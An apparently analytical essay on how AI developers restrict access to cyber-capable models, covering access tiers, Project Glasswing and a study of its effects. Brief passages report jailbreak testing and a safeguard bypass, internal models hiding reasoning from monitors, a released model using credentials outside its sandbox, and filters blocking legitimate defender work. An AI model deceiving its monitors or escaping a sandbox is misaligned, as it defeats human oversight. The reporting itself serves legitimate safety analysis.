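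OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April. Anyone who passed the checks got existing models that refused fewer security tasks. Those willing to undergo further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers called Blue and Red.

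Anthropic offered one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. For Mythos 5, Anthropic can choose which of these safeguards to lift for each group, so it planned to give biologists a version that would help with biology but still refuse to help with hacking.

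By autumn, both companies were combining these designs. The table shows the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in Daybreak, as OpenAI describes it.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Help with responding to attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Help with authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
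| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Help with authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some models, but usually not from the strongest |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from the strongest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

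### Who gets to defend themselves

A week after Anthropic announced its chosen partners, OpenAI objected to this way of granting access in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, applied increasingly by automated systems, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. In February it had predicted that many models with hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If that was right, a short list of partners would leave most defenders without help when attackers got those models.

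Anthropic kept the first group small to give defenders a head start in fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them, The Standard reported. It also chose members whose security matters to many other people. When it expanded the project in June, Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The maker of an operating system can protect all its users by fixing one flaw, whereas a small firm that tests its own network mainly protects itself. The first few dozen members may therefore provide a large share of the benefit, while each later member adds less benefit but still some risk.

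The companies were also deciding about different models. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of a model OpenAI already offered to the public, and OpenAI believed its safeguards were good enough for wide use. Anthropic did not believe its safeguards were good enough to release Mythos Preview widely. Once OpenAI had a comparably worrying model, it acted much more like Anthropic. It first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it later closed Daybreak Red to individual applicants. It now considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to judge by an objective rule. Anthropic, meanwhile, loosened its restrictions and opened its lowest tier to anyone who can verify their identity and describe their security work.

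Anthropic had the better argument for the first weeks of a model with a large lead and untested safeguards. OpenAI's objection gets stronger over time, as the most important software gets fixed and attackers find substitutes. Published criteria also help at any stage, because rejected applicants can see what is missing and outsiders can check for favouritism.

Identity checks cannot show what someone intends to do with a model. A criminal with no record could pass, and so could an honest firm with one dishonest employee. Both companies therefore also watch how people use the models. Anthropic keeps data from all use of Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days and promises to use it only for safety. OpenAI warned that customers might get less access to its most permissive models if it cannot keep their data or if they use the models through another company's platform. Forrester's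 *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers with secrets to protect that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data were now closely connected.

### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

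This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would need eight attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with two against GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can notice an account that keeps trying, so OpenAI adds classifiers, looks for abuse spread over several conversations, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. The 91.5 per cent figure covers only the model's own refusals, so it probably understates the protection of the whole system.

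Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester made single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it would catch people before they used them widely.

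The bypass that led to the June suspension shows that this caution was justified. It got past a system that had withstood all this testing, which suggests that a good result before release is only moderate evidence of how well a model will resist bypasses once the public can use it. A developer should have a plan for withdrawing or repairing the model before it opens access. It should also be more reluctant to rely on filters in areas such as biology, where one successful bypass could be disastrous.

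### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would catch harmless requests. It reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that the model performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

That average does not show which users the filters interrupt most. If security staff and biologists accounted for 4 per cent of sessions and the filters interrupted all of those sessions, the average would still be under 5 per cent. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model. This was better than refusing them, since the older model was still highly capable, but it kept many scientists from using the abilities that made the new model valuable to them.

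Anthropic later removed many of these blocks. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In November, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology, and Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before.

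If Anthropic is right about that, many of the earlier blocks protected nobody. This supports the claim that developers learn from staged release, because ordinary use showed the company where its filters were too broad. But early users had harmless requests blocked before the company learned this. A developer can justify strict filters at launch if it keeps measuring how many harmless requests they block, but the justification weakens if the filters stay in place because nobody is measuring this.

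OpenAI had similar problems. By August many defenders found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra to interrupt legitimate work too. If the system flags an action as possibly exceeding Astra's authority, a person using ChatGPT may be able to review it and continue, but a task started by another program stops. This could be a serious problem for a company that runs long jobs overnight. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses.

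### Leaks

Restricted access fails if unapproved people get in, and that risk grows with the number of approved organisations. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control of an account in any month, the chance of at least one loss that month is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200 and 86 per cent with 2,000.

Unauthorized access through an account is usually much less serious than the theft of a model's weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices. A developer that hosts its model can therefore tolerate some leaks that would be unacceptable if it handed out copies.

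Anthropic asks more of users in its higher tiers. Red Team Access requires strong login protection, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. Anthropic's systems enforce some of the rules. For example, if an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back under the limit. For controls such as background checks, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they comply, and a false or careless statement could go unnoticed.

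The model's answers can also leak. An approved user could pass on an exploit, or a rival could collect answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such attempts, but they have to distinguish a rival's questions from those of an ordinary heavy user. Restrictions are therefore better at delaying the spread of a capability than at preventing it.

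### People left out

Many defenders do not qualify for the most capable tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who argued that a capability "barely moves the needle" when only 200 organisations have it. He welcomed Fable 5 because everyone could use it on their own systems. That was too optimistic, because when Fable 5's classifiers caught a cybersecurity request, the request was sent to an older model.

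Anthropic's own tests give some idea of what people without access lose. Of 1,829 flaws that others had already published, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 per cent, a difference of about 150 flaws. Unapproved defenders are worse off than this comparison suggests, because the public version of Opus has its safeguards on. Still, weaker models find most of what the strongest one finds, at least among known flaws, so being left out is only a partial loss.

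Small organisations have more trouble proving that they are trustworthy. A security-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. These checks are reasonable for unknown applicants, but they exclude a talented newcomer who works alone. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer because so many had applied.

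Academics may be given access and still be unable to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers AI tools or computing, including Anthropic's programme for life scientists. Nine stated who could apply, but for eight or nine of them it was unclear whether researchers could start their intended work without further institutional approval. Lavinda also followed one award of 25 seats at a US university whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking for approval, she had received an automatic ticket but no decision. One case cannot show how common such delays are, and most of the programmes did not involve dangerous capabilities, but the case does show that a developer cannot remove every barrier by approving more people.

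Foreign defenders' access depends on whether the developer, and increasingly the US government, trusts their country. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the June expansion of Glasswing reached NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and companies such as Samsung. It lists 14 of the 15 new countries, most of them US allies in Europe, Asia and the Pacific. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, although people there use much of the same software.

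Developers have tried to help people who don't qualify for access to restricted models. OpenAI lets approved partners use its restricted models on behalf of customers, without giving those customers access. Anthropic permits something similar, and lets business customers outside its verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which organisations everywhere can use for free. A small company may prefer to receive a finished repair if nobody on its staff can operate a powerful model.

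These measures reduce the harm of exclusion but leave defenders dependent on the developer and its partners. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that defenders cannot safely rely on a few companies, because those companies control the price, who gets access and how far anyone can inspect the tools. They recommend combining several models, including open-weight ones, with older methods of finding flaws. This advice is sensible even if restrictions are justified, because a developer or a government may withdraw a model without warning, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

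### Profit and power

A company can make money by restricting its own model. When Fable 5 appeared, Forrester noted that Mythos Preview was still the most expensive major model, so critics could reasonably suspect that Anthropic was profiting from scarcity.

The later prices make this less likely, because a company trying to profit from scarcity would probably charge more for the version that few people can get. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, less than half of what it had charged for Mythos Preview. It lowered the price of both versions again in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Waiting also put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise hostile to Anthropic, quotes Amodei as saying in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably given up a significant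 part of a lead of several months. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public for part of that time.

The chosen partners may profit more clearly, because a security company with access can offer its customers a service that rivals cannot match. OpenAI's arrangement with partners builds this advantage into the programme. A developer could limit the advantage by admitting competing firms on the same terms and publishing its reasons for any refusal.

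Access also gives approved users power. Software products share many components, so an organisation that searches its own code with a very capable model may learn how to attack other people's systems. Anthropic allows only security work, but it may be hard to tell from a search whether the user means to report a flaw or keep it secret. This is more worrying when the user is a government or a military alliance, which may have reasons to attack as well as defend. Wider access would reduce approved users' advantage, but it would also give more people the means to attack. A developer can address part of the problem without widening access by requiring approved users to report the flaws they find in other people's software and checking its records for unreported ones.

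The developer keeps the most power because it writes the criteria, reviews the applications and can withdraw access. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, rather than the companies, define the tiers. The developer is also exempt from the restrictions it places on others, and by November 2026 some people in the industry were considering whether only the developer should have the model.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

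*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people at the companies and in the wider field were considering whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others thought the companies should stop training new models.

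Internal-only use prevents some harm, because criminals without access to a model cannot misuse it and rivals cannot train on its answers. The public could still get some of the benefits, because a company can publish a model's work without releasing the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. This works well in mathematics, where other people can check a proof without trusting the system that produced it. It would work less well for a large program, where reviewers could miss a hidden flaw.

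Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first point, because an unreleased model took part in it.

It is also unclear how well companies understand the models they would be keeping, and a company that cannot tell whether a model is safe enough to release has reason to worry about using it internally too. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a false account of it. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, Anthropic's latest released model, Mythos 5.2, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. That is an improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion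 more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

Keeping its best models internal would also widen a developer's lead over everyone else. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. At 1.9 times the normal speed, a company would gain nearly 11 months a year on rivals that had no such help. The real gain would be smaller, because rivals have capable models too and research also depends on computing power. But a company could still use each hidden model to build a stronger one, while the public and most of the government judged the company's abilities by models that were already out of date.

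Anthropic's November pause on general release is a temporary form of this policy. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic alone would decide what was enough to end the pause. Scripps News reported that Amodei, when he announced the pause, also called for stronger risk assessments that would cover models used only inside a company, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders. Such testing matters more for an internal model than for a public one, because customers and independent researchers cannot find an internal model's faults. A developer that keeps a model to itself should therefore give outside evaluators access from the first day of internal use and let them publish what they find.

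## Equipping defenders first

Withholding or restricting a model delays attackers, but the flaws they would exploit remain until someone fixes them. Defender-first release is meant to let defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable one.

### From differential development to differential access

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, but may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. A defence that arrives before a threat may entirely prevent harm that a later one could only limit.

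Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related case in 2023 for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wanted people to build technologies that make protection easier than attack, such as vaccines and more secure software. He also distrusted plans that put a few people in control of a dangerous technology, because those people might abuse their power.

A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so nobody can speed up the protective technology while slowing down the dangerous one. A 2025 cybersecurity proposal, called differential access, therefore varies who gets the model. It criticised developers for basing access on how criminals might misuse a capability, without considering which defenders could use it safely.

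The proposal describes three approaches, which become stricter as the model's hacking ability grows:

| Approach | Danger of the capability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower | Everyone, or many defenders whom the developer actively helps to adopt it |
| Manage Access | Medium | Vetted defenders, with priority for those whose work protects others |
| Deny by Default | Highest | A select few under constant monitoring, or in the extreme only the developer and governments |

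The developer also rates each defender on how much other people depend on it and how securely it can handle the model. A large software maker may score high on both. A small water company's customers depend on it heavily, but it may have nobody who can run a powerful model safely. Under the proposal, a trusted operator would keep the model and use it to stage attacks on such organisations, with their permission, to show them their weaknesses.

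Anthropic's April 2026 decision came closest to Deny by Default, because the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and chose which organisations could use it. This also gave one company the kind of control that Buterin distrusted.

### What the argument assumes

The case for equipping defenders first has three premises:

1. The developer can tell who the defenders are.
2. The defenders will act before attackers get the capability.
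3. Defenders gain more from the capability than attackers do.

Defenders are easiest to identify when their role is public, as with Microsoft, which maintains Windows. Identifying them gets harder as the developer extends access to small firms and individuals. It is hardest with governments, which may use the same model to defend their own networks and attack other people's.

Giving defenders a head start prevents an attack only if they find the flaw, the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix before an attacker strikes. Suppose defenders find 60 per cent of the flaws that attackers would later have found, makers fix half of those in time, and 70 per cent of users install the fixes. The head start then removes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of the danger. A better model that found 80 per cent of the flaws would raise this to 28 per cent. Helping makers to fix 80 per cent of the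 first model's finds in time would raise it to about 34 per cent.

Three points support the third premise, even though an attacker needs only one working flaw and a defender has to fix them all. One patch to a popular program can protect everyone who installs it. Makers can also check new code before they release it, when attackers have not yet seen it. And old software contains flaws that built up over decades, so whoever searches first with a much better tool finds the most. If defenders go first and fix what they find, attackers who later get an equally good model will search software with fewer flaws left. They may still find plenty if their model is better or finds different flaws.

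Market prices give some idea of how much an attacker can lose when a flaw is patched. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for iPhone zero-days, which are flaws Apple doesn't yet know about. A zero-day loses most of that value once Apple fixes it. But in Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, which Pesoli and colleagues also cite, attackers got in through a software flaw in 20 per cent of cases and through stolen or misused login details in 22 per cent. Equipping defenders to find flaws does little to prevent breaches that use login details.

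### The model, a scanner or a finished patch

A developer can give defenders the model itself, a tool that runs the model for them, or the results of its own search.

Defenders who have the model can use it in ways the developer did not plan. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank with access detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A tool that only scanned code would not have helped. But the same freedom lets a dishonest or careless user direct the model at somebody else's systems.

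In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. It therefore made Claude Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask it to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

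A scanner can still help an attacker, because a list of flaws is useful even without exploits. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into a private account. A developer that offers a scanner widely therefore needs a way to notice customers scanning other people's software.

If the developer sends only finished reports, a program's maintainers still have to check each one and write or approve the fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with little time for this.

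Anthropic's early results suggest that this lack of time can matter more than the quality of the model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used an older public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic had also been reporting flaws that the much stronger Mythos Preview found in open-source software, and by 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. The counts are not strictly comparable, since the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. But they are a good reason to give a scanner to companies that can act on its findings immediately, even if the developer never gives them its strongest model.

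### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began by giving defenders access to the model itself, Mythos Preview. The eleven outside launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. IBM joined in May.

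Anthropic promised participants, including the 40 or so additional organisations, up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations were far smaller than the credits, although much of the extra work would fall on open-source maintainers.

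Participants could search their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with each other as much as they could, and committed to report publicly within 90 days.

In an update published after 45 days, Anthropic reported a total of more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Most partners had each found hundreds of them, and several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet services company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

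In Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the partners' total included unchecked ratings, and the model was about as accurate on their code, the number of serious flaws would be nearer 6,000, which is still large for a few weeks' work.

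Mozilla's results are easier to assess because it shipped fixes for the flaws in a product. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues, and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources that April.

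This was partly due to the system Mozilla had built around the model, which wrote tests, ran many searches at once, removed duplicates, tracked each bug and checked the patches before release. A defender without such a system might get a similar list of suspected flaws but be unable to do much with it.

An early count by the security company VulnCheck found much less public evidence of the project's effect. Of the 75 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited the company's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing. The count was a useful check on the project's publicity but a weak measure of its achievements, because software makers usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it and need not say which tool found it.

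Many of the organisations Anthropic added in June came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. By then many partners were using the model to write patches and check new code before release.

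In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, replacing the project's separate list with a scheme that has published criteria.

### Mosk's study of the first six months

The most careful study of whether early access helped is Mosk's, published in November 2026. He counted the vulnerabilities that 13 firms with access (the launch partners, Anthropic and IBM) disclosed in the six months before and after the launch. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of them could join later. Adding nine Russian firms, which had published only ten flaws between them, made almost no difference.

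Mosk used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in disclosures at firms without access from the change at firms with it. The result is the effect of access, provided that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk's estimate was 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, which means that access raised disclosures by about 120 per cent (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). For a firm that had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, that meant about 36 more.

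Several checks support the result. The two groups showed no significant difference in trend before the partners got the model, and when Mosk tested a false launch date a year earlier, he found no effect. The number of disclosed flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase was not just in trivial flaws. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

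Mosk found a smaller and less certain effect when he compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China. Relative to those firms, the partners' disclosures rose by about 40 per cent. He had to end this comparison in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The shorter period probably explains part of the difference between the two estimates, since the partners' disclosures kept rising through the summer. The 40 per cent estimate deserves more weight for anyone who doubts that Chinese firms are a fair comparison.

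Mosk's finding that fixes were no slower is based on reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which tells software makers about flaws found by outsiders and records when it sent each report. He could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The teams that distribute the Linux operating system also passed on fixes for the partners' software as fast as they had before the launch.

#### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

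Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the partners with the large firms outside China. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed flaws within three months, both before and after the launch.

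These findings are compatible because the share exploited depends on how many flaws the firms disclose. Suppose the firms disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6, or 1.5 per cent. If the firms then disclose 800 a month and attackers still exploit 6, the share falls to 0.75 per cent without any drop in attacks.

The same explanation could also account for the fall in the share of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already using when the maker disclosed them. Makers often learn of a zero-day because someone detects an attack, but they find other flaws by searching their code. A large increase in searching therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. Mosk concludes that attackers were not yet using the extra flaws, as a successful head start would require, but he did not find that the head start had prevented attacks.

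It may be too early to see that effect. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used that summer. The partners also had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within half a year. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, but not a moderate change in either direction. He calls the fall in the share suggestive.

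The result is still mildly reassuring, because there was no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Doubling disclosures might have led to many more attacks, since each disclosure tells attackers where a flaw was. Researchers did publish more demonstration exploits, roughly in proportion to the extra disclosures.

#### Outside researchers

Mosk also followed 7,237 independent researchers who had no access to the model and had each been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Such researchers often earn a reward for each valid report. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop working.

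This suggests some of the benefit spread to firms without the model, because skilled people moved to code it had not searched. A typical researcher who had concentrated on the partners' software reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of that decline may have begun before the launch. Outsiders' reports to the partners still tripled overall, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024.

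#### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic chose partners that were large, important and well staffed, so the study cannot show what a small company would gain from the same model. The Chinese firms differed in size and could use Chinese AI models, but Mosk found no sign that their disclosure rules changed around the launch.

The study also cannot show whether users installed the makers' patches, and it does not cover flaws that the partners had found but not yet disclosed. The increase Mosk measured comes to about 470 disclosures a month for all 13 firms, far below the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and about 50 partners found in the first weeks. The finding that fixes were no slower may therefore apply only to the flaws that had already been disclosed.

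### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

That queue is the most serious practical objection to Project Glasswing. In a bipartisan letter published by Rep. Bob Latta's office, 35 members of the US House of Representatives noted that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had discovered were still unpatched when it announced the project. This was unsurprising, as the search had just begun, but the later figures are more worrying.

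*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), those totals had risen to 5,087 and 629.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
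| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week between those dates, and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is probably somewhat less serious than the figures suggest. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the figures include minor flaws that they may reasonably leave alone. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. But more findings were still waiting for review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws that Claude models had found.

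The cost of a repair helps to explain the delay. Pesoli and colleagues divide the work into finding suspected flaws, checking them, preparing fixes, and getting the fixes reviewed and released. The cost of each accepted fix is the total cost of these steps divided by the number of real flaws. Suppose a search costs $100,000 and produces 1,000 suspected flaws, and checking them costs another $400,000 and confirms that 900 are real. If preparing and reviewing each fix costs $2,000, the total is $2.3 million, or about $2,560 per fix. Making the search free would reduce this only to about $2,440.

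Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average to patch, so 50 such reports at once could occupy a small project for a long time.

Supporters of the project can reply, mostly correctly, that a long list of unpatched flaws leaves nobody worse off, because the flaws existed before anyone found them. But the list is dangerous if someone steals it, and a flood of reports may take maintainers away from a flaw that attackers are already using. The objection is therefore a better reason to change what developers give defenders than to give them nothing. A report that comes with a tested patch takes less of a maintainer's time than a bare warning, and paying reviewers may prevent more attacks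 than searching for more flaws.

A finished patch creates a different danger, since attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw and then attack people who have not updated. Researchers had GLM-5.3 work backwards in this way with Firefox. To manage the risk, software makers by convention keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. Secrecy works less well when a model can work out the details from the patch. Defender-first release could then make people who update promptly safer but put people who update slowly in more danger, at least for a while.

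### The secrecy dispute

Partners could not at first warn everyone who might be at risk. In a May 2026 letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that a non-disclosure agreement kept participants from telling other organisations about critical flaws (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He said that a large hospital or utility with access to the model, for example, should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software. He made the same request of OpenAI's access programme.

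Anthropic loosened the terms that month. Partners could now share findings, tools and code with security teams at other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*. They could also say publicly that they belonged to the project. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* dated the change to the day Gottheimer released his letter, but Techzine reported that Anthropic had told partners the week before. It is therefore unclear how much the letter influenced the change.

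Anthropic and Gottheimer also disagreed about what the earlier terms had been. An Anthropic spokesperson said there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that the partners had wanted confidentiality. It is plausible that they did, because a company has good reason to keep its unpatched flaws private, to protect its customers and to avoid embarrassment.

If a bank finds a flaw in its own private software, telling other banks gives them nothing to fix and creates more people who might leak it. But if the flaw is in a component that hundreds of organisations use, silence leaves all of them exposed. They may be able to protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by switching off the affected feature. A developer can write this distinction into its terms from the start, requiring partners to tell the maker of any shared component promptly and allowing them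 to warn its other users once those users can do something useful in response. Partners could share methods of finding and repairing flaws much more freely, since these reveal no particular flaw.

Anthropic's revised terms let partners decide whether to share. This removed the obstacle Gottheimer complained about, but partners could still choose not to share.

### Defenders outside the programme

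Gottheimer also complained that the project excluded many organisations with vulnerabilities of their own. In their letter to the National Cyber Director, the House members asked the government to "expand controlled defensive access to these tools" through a voluntary framework, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026).

People outside the programme get some protection from it. Anyone who uses Windows, Firefox or Linux benefits when its maintainers fix a flaw, and Mosk's results suggest that displaced researchers also helped other software makers. But an organisation that wrote its own software gets little from patches to somebody else's. It may face more attacks if criminals turn to easier targets as the most popular products become harder to break.

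Excluding Chinese firms can also harm people in countries whose firms do have access. The Chinese makers with the most disclosed flaws in Mosk's data included Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, which sell home and office routers. Attackers exploit flaws in Chinese routers and cameras on a large scale to build networks of infected devices, which they can use against targets anywhere.

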